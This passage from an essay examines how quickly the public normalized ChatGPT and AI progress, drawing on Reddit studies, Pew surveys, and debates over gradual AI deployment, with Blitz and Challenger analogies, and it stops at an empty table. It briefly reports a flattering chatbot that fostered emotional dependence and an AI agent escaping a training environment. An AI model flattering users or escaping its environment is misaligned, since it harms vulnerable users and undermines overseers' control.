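If she relies on the false memory, the next advance will surprise her almost as much as the last one did. Fischhoff and Beyth describe the same problem in a person who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50%. He may resolve to be ready for events he rates at 50%, which leaves him unprepared for the next event he rates at 30%.

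A shift from 5% to 40% is large but not absurd. The line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data implies that students who had given a 5% chance to an event that then happened would typically remember giving it more than 50%, although some points on that line come from five answers or fewer. A shift of 11 points, about the average in Fischhoff's first experiment, would still greatly weaken what the forecaster learns from the event. She would remember 16%, her belief in fast progress would rise to 19% instead of 60%, and she would give the next achievement a 13% chance instead of 37%.

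## How fast ChatGPT became ordinary, 2022 to 2026

People who now say that ChatGPT never amazed them may be misremembering, just as forecasters misremember their forecasts. Posts and survey answers from the time are better evidence. They suggest that people's expectations of ChatGPT changed within three years, but their worry about AI did not fade and their attention kept returning.

### How long attention lasts

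Researchers have measured how interest in a single event fades, on scales from hours to years. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, studied about a million users of Digg, a website where readers voted for news stories. They modelled a story's votes as

N(t) = (1 + r(t)X(t)) × N(t−1)

N(t) is the number of votes the story has by time t, X(t) is a random growth rate, and r(t) is the story's novelty, which starts at 1 and falls towards zero. Suppose a story has 100 votes and X is 0.2. It gains 20 votes in the next period if r is still 1, but only 2 if r has fallen to 0.1. Novelty drops steeply at first and then more slowly, with a characteristic time of about one hour, according to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007). Stories also gain votes more slowly because they move off Digg's front page, so boredom explains only part of the slowdown.

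Over years, attention seems to fade in two stages. Candia and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in citations of papers and patents and in online interest in songs, films and biographies, as *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) explains. People first keep a subject alive by talking about it, which is called communicative memory. Some of it then passes into cultural memory, such as books and archives, and fades more slowly. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (2020) defines a rate for each step, and together they give

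S(t) = N / (p + k − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p+k)t) + k·e^(−qt)]

S(t) is the attention left after time t, and N is the attention at the start. People forget what is in communicative memory at rate p and what is in cultural memory at rate q, and material passes from the first to the second at rate k. With invented yearly rates of 1.5 for p, 0.1 for q and 0.5 for k, attention that starts at 100 falls to 34 after one year, 23 after two and 18 after four.

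The surge of attention after a public figure's death fades within weeks. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) averaged 2,362 records of how often people were mentioned after they died. Each death produced a burst of mentions on top of a steady background. The burst became smaller than the background after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

These curves don't fit ChatGPT well, because they describe one event with nothing new after it. OpenAI kept releasing models, and each release could start a new burst of attention. Search and news counts are also hard to interpret. Someone who searched for "ChatGPT" in December 2022 was probably curious about it, but someone who did so in 2026 may just have been trying to reach the website. An article about OpenAI's finances counts as news about ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that anyone is surprised by ChatGPT.

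Discussion forums give a better idea of what holds people's attention. Dai and colleagues found a median of 107 substantial posts a day on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, over its first three years. In the week after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, there were 4,898 posts, about five times the usual rate. The paper gives an average of 700 a day for that week, but its dates span eight days, which makes the average about 610.

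### What users thought worth posting

The r/ChatGPT forum opened the day after ChatGPT's release, so its posts cover the whole process of people getting used to the chatbot. Dai and colleagues collected posts from 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2025. After removing deleted posts and those with very few words or comments, they had 137,154 posts by 89,346 users.

The researchers drew their categories from the posts rather than choosing them in advance. A program converted each post into numbers that represent its meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a kind of neural network that describes each item with a few features from a longer list, then found 128 recurring features. A language model named the features, using labels such as "requests for help". The researchers dropped features that were too vague or too rare, along with those about pictures, video and product releases, which left 86. The language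 model then labeled every post, and the researchers tracked the daily share of posts with each label, smoothed over 30 days.

They looked for a steady rise or fall over the whole period and for a bend in the trend at any of twelve major product releases. They counted a bend only if it appeared in at least half of 100 random resamplings of the posts.

The clearest sign of normalization is how the 5,568 requests for help changed over time. In January 2023, 61% were questions about how to use ChatGPT or requests for guidance. By November 2025, only 26% were. Over the same period, complaints that ChatGPT was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32% of requests, and people who make this complaint must already have a definite idea of what ChatGPT should do.

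The shift from "how to" questions to complaints may be less clear-cut than these figures suggest. The share of help requests that fitted none of the categories also grew, from 22% to 37%, so complaints account for less than half of what replaced the "how to" questions. A lack of beginners can't explain the change, because new users were still arriving in large numbers. But a beginner in 2025 could ask a colleague, or ChatGPT itself, instead of strangers on Reddit.

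Changes in other topics also suggest that ChatGPT had become familiar. Users often compared it with Google Search at first but rarely did later. Posts about particular uses, such as programming or the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, became less common, perhaps because these uses no longer seemed worth announcing. Some of those conversations may also have moved to specialist forums.

Users also posted less speculation about what future models might do and how language models represent knowledge. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people had come to take improvement for granted and cared more about whether ChatGPT works than how it works. This fits Wilson and Gilbert's view that people stop thinking about something once they feel they understand it. The decline would also be expected if users no longer asked whether the next model might be very different from the last.

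The word "chatbot" became less common as people said "ChatGPT" instead. Among posts that still used "bot" or "chatbot", the share discussing the psychological effects of chatbots on people rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025. People seem to have gone back to the more distant word "chatbot" to raise a concern.

People post on Reddit about what they think is worth saying, which can differ greatly from what they do. If everyone used ChatGPT for programming and nobody mentioned it, the topic would disappear from the forum. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the general population. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT became ordinary to talk about among its keener users, but a retired person who tried it twice may not have gone through the same stages.

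### Attachment grew as novelty faded

Posts about feelings for ChatGPT were becoming more common while most other topics were becoming routine. The earliest that Dai and colleagues found was from March 2023. Posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist and about being attached to it as a companion began to rise steadily around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

Of the posts, 2,253 were about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, but only 364 were about both. People who wrote only about therapy worried about privacy more than most, and a fifth of their posts told a personal story of how ChatGPT had helped. Those who wrote only about companionship hardly mentioned privacy, but were more likely to give ChatGPT a name, wonder whether it was sentient and complain that it had recently got worse.

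People also more often cited mental health as a reason for being grateful to ChatGPT. Among posts about its positive effects, the share about mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% after it, while the share about productivity stayed at about 23%.

It is less certain that GPT-4o caused the change. The method allowed trends to change only on release dates, so it would also have assigned a shift in late April or early June to one of those dates. ChatGPT had also gained memory of past conversations in April 2024, which could itself have encouraged attachment. The researchers don't claim to have proved what caused the change.

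Public discussion came much later. OpenAI did not act until April 2025, when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. To find out whether anyone could have noticed sooner, Dai and colleagues designed a monitoring system called PuLSE and ran it on the old posts in order, as if they were arriving live. It raises an alert when a topic becomes clearly more common than before, and it limits the risk of false alarms however long it runs. It would have detected the growth in emotional posts by October 2024, six months before OpenAI acted. The researchers already knew what had happened when they built it, so detecting a trend that nobody has spotted would be a fairer test.

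Only about 1.6% of the forum's posts concerned therapy and 2.1% companionship. In an OpenAI study, just under 2% of messages concerned companionship or other social or emotional topics. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a small percentage of them could be millions of people. The case also shows that a product can become dull to most of its users while it starts to matter in a new way to some of them.

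### More use, no less worry

Surveys can show whether the wider public felt calmer as it used AI more. Since 2021, Pew has asked US adults how they feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" (Pew Research Center, 2026). In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited, and the share was almost the same in 2022. It jumped in 2023 and has since stayed within two points of 52%, which is about the survey's margin of error.

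The table shows this alongside ChatGPT use in each age group. The figures on use come from Gottfried and colleagues, and those on concern come from McClain and Park. Pew slightly changed its question about use in 2026.

| Age | Used ChatGPT, 2023 | Used ChatGPT, 2026 | More concerned, 2023 | More concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 61% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 55% | 48% | 51% |
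| 50–64 | 13% | 37% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 19% | 61% | 59% |

ChatGPT use grew most among people aged 30 to 49, whose concern about AI barely changed, and second most among adults under 30, whose concern rose sharply. If using ChatGPT calmed people down, concern should have fallen most in these groups. People aged 50 to 64 were the only group whose concern fell every year while their use rose. The share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good also fell for a while, but by 2026 it was almost back to its 2023 level.

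The share who were more excited than concerned followed a different course, falling from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2026. Most of this fall came before many people could have grown tired of ChatGPT, which only 18% of adults had ever used in 2023. So it can't be explained by hedonic adaptation, which research suggests wears down delight sooner than worry. That explanation fits adults under 30 better. They were the earliest users, and the share of them who were more excited than concerned fell from 19% to 11% between 2024 and 2026.

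Some worries became more common. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults in 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among those under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. People also seem to have kept noticing AI's progress, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% thought it was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. However, people can pick up this opinion from the news without having seen any progress themselves.

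Users credited chatbots with useful but unexciting benefits. Three in ten US adults, or about 60% of those who used chatbots, said chatbots helped their productivity. Only 8% of adults, or about one user in six, said chatbots made them happier. The Swedish lottery winners similarly gained more in lasting satisfaction than in happiness.

### Students and staff at one university

Ulster University, in Northern Ireland, has surveyed its students and staff about AI every February since 2024. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (Gerard, Macleod and colleagues, 2026) compares the three surveys. People rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements such as "Artificial Intelligence has value in education."

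The paper gives its total sample as 1,665, but the numbers in its table of participants add up to 2,023. The difference of 358 is exactly the number of responses from non-teaching staff, so the stated total almost certainly omits them by mistake, though the results include them. The 2,023 figure counts responses rather than individuals, because the university recruited a new sample each year and let people take part again.

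Between 2024 and 2026, students' ratings of their own experience with AI text tools rose by 0.39 points, teaching staff's by 0.75 and non-teaching staff's by 0.87. Students also agreed more strongly that AI was common in coursework. But their belief that AI has value in education fell by about a quarter of a point, and they became less convinced that it is used there for good and helpful reasons. Most of the fall came in the last year. More familiarity went with less approval, as it did among young adults in Pew's surveys.

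According to the paper's results section, students became slightly more willing to restrict AI in coursework, doctoral researchers became less willing, and teaching staff did not change significantly. The discussion section instead says that students became less willing and teaching staff more willing. The results section is the better guide because it matches the paper's table of statistical tests, so the paper's summary, in which students embraced AI while staff held back, is too simple. Average opinion was close to neutral in every group, so no group had moved far.

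Trust in AI to mark students' work did not change. Almost nobody trusted it to do this in any of the three years, and nearly half of respondents strongly disagreed with the idea. People can evidently get used to AI in one role without becoming more willing to accept it in another. But the surveys began more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they do not cover the period when it was newest.

### What happened when new models came out

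If people were growing steadily more numb to AI, each new model should have drawn a weaker reaction than the last. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined how Reddit users reacted to new models from several companies, using 668,063 posts from 20 forums written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model identified the AI models mentioned in each post and labeled the writer's feelings about them as positive, negative or neutral. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of three people on a sample of 150 posts.

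The share of neutral posts about OpenAI's models fell from about 45% in late 2022 to 33% in late 2025. Negative posts rose from 27% to 46%, and positive ones hardly changed. Posts about Google changed in a similar way, but less. If users were growing numb, neutral posts should have become more common, since a numb user has little to be pleased or angry about.

Sentiment toward OpenAI worsened steadily in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The adaptation-level model predicts this, because users' standards catch up with a product that stays much the same. But sentiment toward Anthropic, which makes Claude, improved over two years. Positive posts rose from about 20% to 35% and negative ones fell from 49% to 27%, so growing familiarity with chatbots did not make users more critical of every company.

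The table shows, in percentage points, how the mood changed after five releases. For each release, the researchers compared equal periods before and after.

| Release | Change in positive posts | Change in negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | −8.1 | +16.0 |

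Many of these reactions had little to do with how clever the model was. Claude 4 came out with the general release of Claude Code, a programming tool, and much of the praise was for what people could do with it. DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company, drew so many new users that it kept failing. Posts that mentioned only a DeepSeek model rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it. Many came from people who were angry because they wanted to use it and could not get in, so their posts don't show numbness.

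When GPT-4o launched, people expected more than they got. OpenAI had demonstrated a model that talked, listened and saw, but several of these features were missing or limited at launch. The share of posts about the gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest increase in the study. Eighteen months earlier, hardly anyone would have expected to hold a spoken conversation with a computer program. Now people were annoyed that they had to wait for it, because they had adapted to the feature before they could use it, as prisoners adapt to freedom before their release.

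#### The protest against GPT-5

GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study, largely because it replaced GPT-4o. Some users felt they had lost a friend, while others found that their methods for writing or programming no longer worked.

Dai and colleagues found that 1,332 posts from the same week, or 27% of the total, expressed frustration with the new version, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or complained of lost conversations. At least 406 of those posts, about 30%, involved emotional attachment or therapy, a far larger share than these topics have in everyday use.

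The protest over GPT-4o's removal is evidence against the idea that people grow steadily numb to a new technology, but it doesn't show that their wonder had returned. Although GPT-4o no longer surprised its users, they had come to rely on it, and they paid attention when it was gone, as a household does when the electricity fails.

The anger eased after the next release, GPT-5.1. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery because complaints fell considerably but enthusiasm did not rise as much. Their method may have missed delight that lasted only a few days, because they compared periods that could last for months.

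### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Warnings about AI are another test, because people had heard them many times before 2026. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and wrote on X that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". His post had 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that the world was in peril, and his post had about 1 million views in two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives both figures. Anyone comparing them that month could have concluded that the public was getting bored with such warnings.

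On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026) reports that his post had over 150 million views within two days, at least 20 times as many as Leike's. The argument was much the same as before, so its content can't explain the difference in views.

Lichtenberg considers several explanations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Two of his colleagues also backed the account. Politicians from both main American parties responded within about two days, which had not happened after the earlier resignations. Many Americans had also turned against the AI industry over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Between February and March 2026, opinion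 on data centres went from evenly divided to mostly hostile, partly because people feared higher electricity bills.

It may also have been luck. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people repeat a claim because hearing it often makes it seem more plausible, and so others hear it more often too. An accident of timing can start a cascade, which can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The number of views therefore doesn't measure how strong Coxon's case was. It also doesn't show how many people saw the post, since one person can view it several times, though Lichtenberg writes of 100 million accounts.

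These explanations are all compatible, and one episode can't show which mattered most, but they have different implications for numbing. If Hubinger's support made the difference, people could still respond to a stronger signal. If hostility to data centres made the difference, the warning gained force from a grievance unrelated to extinction.

For many readers the warning may have been new, and people can't become habituated to a debate they have never heard of. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a panic among millions of people who had just discovered that leading researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. The same post was tiresome to some readers who had followed the debate for years. Forlini, who reports on AI every day, began her article "Another day, another doomsday AI post".

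Two days of view counts don't show whether the attention lasted. If it faded the way Twitter mentions of a public figure do after their death, it would have fallen below the ordinary level of discussion by the end of September. Attention is also different from coping. A reader who is alarmed for a week but changes nothing is no safer than one who never saw the post, and Forlini complained that Coxon had not said what people were supposed to do.

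### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

AI mathematics sped up suddenly in the second half of 2026. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

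According to the adaptation-level model, people notice when progress speeds up, so they should have noticed a jump this large even if they had grown numb. But djbinder counted solved problems, not reactions to them. Pew's latest question about concern closed in June 2026 and both Reddit studies end in late 2025, all too early to detect a response.

Even a muted public reaction would be hard to interpret, as it was when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. Most people could not say what the Riemann hypothesis is, so someone who ignored the proof may have been tired of AI news or may never have had a reason to care about prime numbers. A useful study would ask mathematicians and the general public the same questions. Mathematicians know how hard these problems were, so their indifference would be much better evidence of numbing.

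### Following the same people

Normalization happens to individuals, but Pew and Ulster University published totals for different samples, and a total can stay steady even when many people change their minds. For example, 50 out of 100 people might be worried about AI in 2023. By 2026, 20 of them might have got used to it and stopped worrying, while 20 of the other 50 had lost work to it and started. A survey would find 50 worried people in both years.

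Totals also can't show whether the people who started using ChatGPT were the ones whose feelings changed. Concern fell among Americans aged 50 to 64 as more of them used it, but those who became less concerned may never have tried it. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so it may already have answers from some of the same people in different years, which would let it check this.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Tailored to you*, did follow the same people, though only for five days. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with access to earlier conversations, one with a summary of their questionnaire answers, or one with no information about them. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalization.

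This suggests that people's view of a chatbot can shift within a week of regular use, long before a yearly survey would record it. But the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions every day. The researchers also excluded anyone who missed a session, which may have removed the people who were getting bored.

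## The argument that fast normalization protects against shock

If a few days of regular use can change how people see a chatbot, as the Google DeepMind trial suggests, that may be good for them. Someone who has got over her astonishment can start thinking about what AI is useful for and what rules it needs. The argument that fast normalization protects people has three premises and a conclusion:

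1. A sudden, large change can distress people, push them into rash decisions or stop them from acting at all.
2. Familiarity weakens these reactions.
3. People who have become familiar with a change can still notice what comes next and respond to it.
4. It is therefore safer to meet a powerful technology gradually than all at once.

### Panic is rarer than officials expect

Disaster researchers have looked for mass panic since the 1950s and seldom found it, although people often picture the shock that way. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, one of the first to study the subject, concluded that panic flight is rare and brief and usually involves few people. After the bombings on London's transport network in July 2005, John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. They found that selfish behaviour was rare and helping was common,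 although most of the passengers were strangers. Survivors may leave out their own worst behaviour, but the witnesses had less reason to.

Expecting panic can itself do harm. In the early months of the Second World War, British officials opposed using London's Underground stations as air-raid shelters, partly because they feared that people would refuse to leave. In September 1940 Londoners bought tickets and stayed on the platforms all night anyway, and the government dropped its opposition.

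A weaker form of the premise still holds, because people can make bad decisions without panicking. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. The drivers may all have been calm. They had also lived with air travel for decades, but that familiarity did little to protect them from the shock of a new way aeroplanes could kill.

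### London and Coventry in 1940

The best-known evidence that familiarity weakens fear comes from the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. In 1938 a group of London psychiatrists warned the Ministry of Health that air raids might cause three psychiatric casualties for every physical one. On the government's casualty forecasts, that meant three to four million cases of panic and other nervous illness within six months. Bombers attacked London night after night from 7 September 1940, and had killed roughly 20,000 people there by the following May. The expected surge in psychiatric patients never came, and Richard Titmuss, in his 1950 official history, found no sign of a rise in suicides or serious mental illness.

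Some later historians suspected that wartime propaganda had exaggerated how well the public coped, and that much distress went unrecorded because people kept it to themselves. Edgar Jones and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2004 and still concluded that civilians had been more resilient than the planners predicted. But they attributed this partly to the useful jobs many civilians had, such as fire-watching, so familiarity was not the only protection.

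The psychologist J. T. MacCurdy tried to explain the calm in *The Structure of Morale* (1943). He pointed out that the dead do not spread alarm, so a city's mood depends on the survivors. Those who have a near miss, and perhaps see a neighbour die, tend to stay frightened, while those who have a remote miss hear the sirens and explosions, find themselves unhurt, and come away excited and feeling slightly invulnerable. A raid on a large city produces far more remote misses than near ones, so it can leave most people bolder than before. MacCurdy based this on observation and clinical reasoning rather than on counts of people's reactions.

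That boldness could also be dangerous. Irving Janis, who reviewed the wartime reports in 1951, described people who grew indifferent to alerts and lax about taking shelter. Some of this was sensible. About eight million people lived in Greater London before the war, so an average resident's chance of dying during the whole eight months was around one in 400, and on a typical night it was far below one in 10,000. Someone might reasonably accept that risk for a night's sleep. But it was a mistake to stay in bed because earlier bombs had missed, since surviving twenty raids did nothing to protect a person from the next.

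Factories lost a great deal of production by stopping work at every siren, so in September 1940 the government told them to treat the siren only as an alert and to keep working until spotters on the roof saw bombers approaching. Workers could safely ignore the siren, which was frequent and vague, because the spotters would warn them of a specific danger.

Coventry offers a rough test of whether small shocks prepare people for a large one. Between August and October 1940, 17 small raids on the city killed 176 people. On the night of 14 November, several hundred bombers killed about 570 and destroyed much of the centre. Investigators from Mass-Observation, a social research organization, reported seeing more open terror and hysteria there in one evening than in all areas over the previous two months. Many factories were working again within weeks, so the shock did not paralyse the city for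 long. Still, the earlier raids seem to have prepared people only for more small raids.

### Releasing AI step by step

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, argues for gradual exposure to AI. The company wanted to release increasingly powerful systems over time because it thought a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one. People would have time to understand what was happening and discover the drawbacks for themselves. Governments could write regulations and the economy could adjust while the stakes were still fairly low.

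This version of the argument depends on people learning from each release, which is different from getting used to it, and barely depends on anyone being calm. A user who is horrified by a new model and writes to her representative is contributing to the learning that OpenAI described, while a user who shrugs may be contributing nothing.

The argument also depends on progress being fairly continuous. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a later statement, says the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, which would have left it only one event to prepare for. The company now expected each system to be one point in a series, so it could learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. The statement presents OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as caution based on the old view. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research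 at OpenAI, disputes this, arguing that the company released GPT-2 in stages and so was already taking the gradual approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, rejects the plan on more basic grounds. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, its builders should wait until they know how to avoid that. Trial and error only works if someone survives to learn from the error. OpenAI partly allowed for this in its 2023 plan. It said that the final stages of the transition might go quickly, and that it would change its approach to deployment if the dangers began to outweigh the benefits.

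Experience with GPT-4o supports both sides. OpenAI learned from releasing it that users were becoming emotionally dependent on a flattering chatbot, a harm few people had planned for. But their attachment had been growing for almost a year before the company acted, and by then it had already released o1, a different kind of model.

#### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI kept the strategy in 2026 but relied on it less. That April, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), again defended gradual release in *Our principles*, arguing that society needs time to contend with each level of capability. He added that it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and he extended the idea to building up society's defences, such as using new models to secure critical software.

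*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) went further in June, calling for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development when safety and society's resilience fell behind. Its example of resilience is the car, which it says became broadly beneficial because societies added seat belts, driving licences, crash tests and traffic laws. The example is less reassuring than they suggest, because Americans got used to cars, and to the deaths they caused, long before making cars much safer. Cars were killing about 30,000 Americans a year by 1930, and the federal government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968.

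Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it slowed development until it had the right safeguards. In September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

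Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that laboratories would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that laboratories obeyed it. The proposal is partly a change of emphasis, since OpenAI's 2023 plan also mentioned outside reviews and slowing down at critical moments. But in 2023 OpenAI mostly expected society to learn from systems after their release, while the new proposal would require proof of safety before a laboratory goes further.

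### Altman's "gentle singularity"

Altman's best-known version of the argument, in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, is about how change feels. He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least people expect. Users who were amazed that AI could write a good paragraph soon wondered when it would write a good novel. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that life becomes unrecognizable. Altman thought people can adapt to almost anything and that living through the singularity would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

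He also observed that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Suppose a capability doubles every year and stands at 100 today. It has risen by about 97 in the past five years and will rise by 3,100 in the next five. The proportions are the same at every other point on the curve. This explains why each year can feel manageable, but it also means the curve would look no different in the year before AI became able to do something catastrophic.

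The essay is fairly accurate about surprise, but it is less clear that people have adapted to AI by coming to terms with it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that people are used to AI mainly in the sense that they have found ways to ignore it. They are busy, so they pick up a few easy uses and do not notice how much more it can do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* similarly calls the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense". People who know only the easy uses have had no gradual exposure to the strongest systems and could still be shocked by them, however relaxed they feel.

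*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* suggests that Altman was trying to make radical change easier for a wary public to accept. It cites a Pew finding that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. This motive doesn't make him wrong, but his essay doesn't protect readers just by making them feel calmer.

Altman's later remarks point in different directions. In June 2026 he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the wonder of electric light probably wore off quickly, but that what people did with electricity lasted. Fortune (2026) reports that in July he said that for the first time in over a decade he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, so even that wonder may have become routine for him. Yet by 30 November he was arguing that superintelligence needed limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says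 He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that this is odd to hear from a man who runs one of the biggest AI companies. Altman has not withdrawn the claim that people adapt to almost anything, but he no longer seems willing to rely on it.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" in a different sense. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal although both transformed society. They treat inventing new AI methods, developing products, deciding to use them and slowly reorganizing work around them as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. They therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, however fast the models improve.

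Their argument is about how much time people have, not whether they should feel calm. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 follow-up, states that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and cites the harm done by flattering chatbots as an effect that surprised most observers. They also found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, because their case had never depended on AI ceasing to improve.

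The word "normal" has still caused trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the rhetoric of calling AI normal. Bear and Knobe's experiment showed that people do tend to hear approval in the word. The historian Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, applies the word only to adoption, which he finds so ordinary that it is boring. A technology can be adopted in an ordinary way and still have serious consequences, as happened with the car.

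A more substantial problem is their claim that AI's risks arise in deployment, not development. If that were always true, slow adoption would give society time to prepare. But the OpenAI agent escaped during training, before any customer had adopted it. The slow reorganization of hospitals or law firms offers no protection from that kind of accident.

Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their position most on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In the 2025 guide, they said the field was nowhere near it, and that even if it happened, it would not overcome the outside obstacles to AI's effects. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the continuity. He still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone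 out of work.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and they distinguish such open-ended work from tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly. OpenAI expects the change sooner, and Altman and Pachocki think AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Kapoor and colleagues stress that existing institutions need serious reform, so they do not assume that slow adoption will be enough by itself.

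### Whether people stay alert and institutions have time

The protection argument depends most on its third premise, that calm people can still notice and respond to further change. That holds if their adaptation level has merely shifted, but not if they have become desensitized. The uproar when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and the response to Jacob Coxon's resignation suggest that the public has not become desensitized. But both reactions followed conspicuous events. The small raids on Coventry did not prepare people for a far larger one, and a gradual danger might never produce an event that people have to notice.

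Noticing is also not enough if nobody has time to act. Suppose that a government needs 18 months to write rules for a new AI model, and that a new model comes out every six months, each twice as capable as the last. By the time the rules take effect, the newest model would be eight times as capable as the one they were written for. If models came out every three months, still doubling in capability each time, it would be 64 times as capable. The case for gradual release therefore depends on institutions having enough time to learn from one system before a much stronger one arrives.

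Slowing down can restore that time. On the day OpenAI proposed its limits, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI. According to Landymore, he delayed the first stage of training the company's next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks may be enough for engineers to run more tests, but no legislature works that fast. Users can get used to a chatbot in that time, and they would probably seem equally calm however far behind their institutions were.

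## The argument that fast normalization dulls recognition of danger

The case against fast normalization rests on the idea that people act on a danger mainly when something unexpected happens. Repeated exposure changes what they expect, so the same event stands out less each time. If the danger has not shrunk, people will respond to it late or not at all. People who feel calm about a technology may also be slow to demand that institutions keep up with it.

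Surprise can fade while harm continues, as Moore and colleagues found with unusual weather. The argument's first step, that people need to be surprised to guard against danger, is weaker because people often protect themselves without being surprised. Drivers fasten their seat belts out of habit, and pilots go through the same checklist even in calm weather. The argument therefore applies best where nobody has yet established a routine precaution, or where people are becoming less strict about an existing one.

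### From damaged seals to the loss of Challenger

The best-documented case of precautions loosening is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch for years and made it the standard example of the normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually accepts warning signs it once treated as unacceptable.

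Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. Engineers had not expected hot gas to touch either ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, responded to growing evidence of damage to the rings.

| Date | New evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
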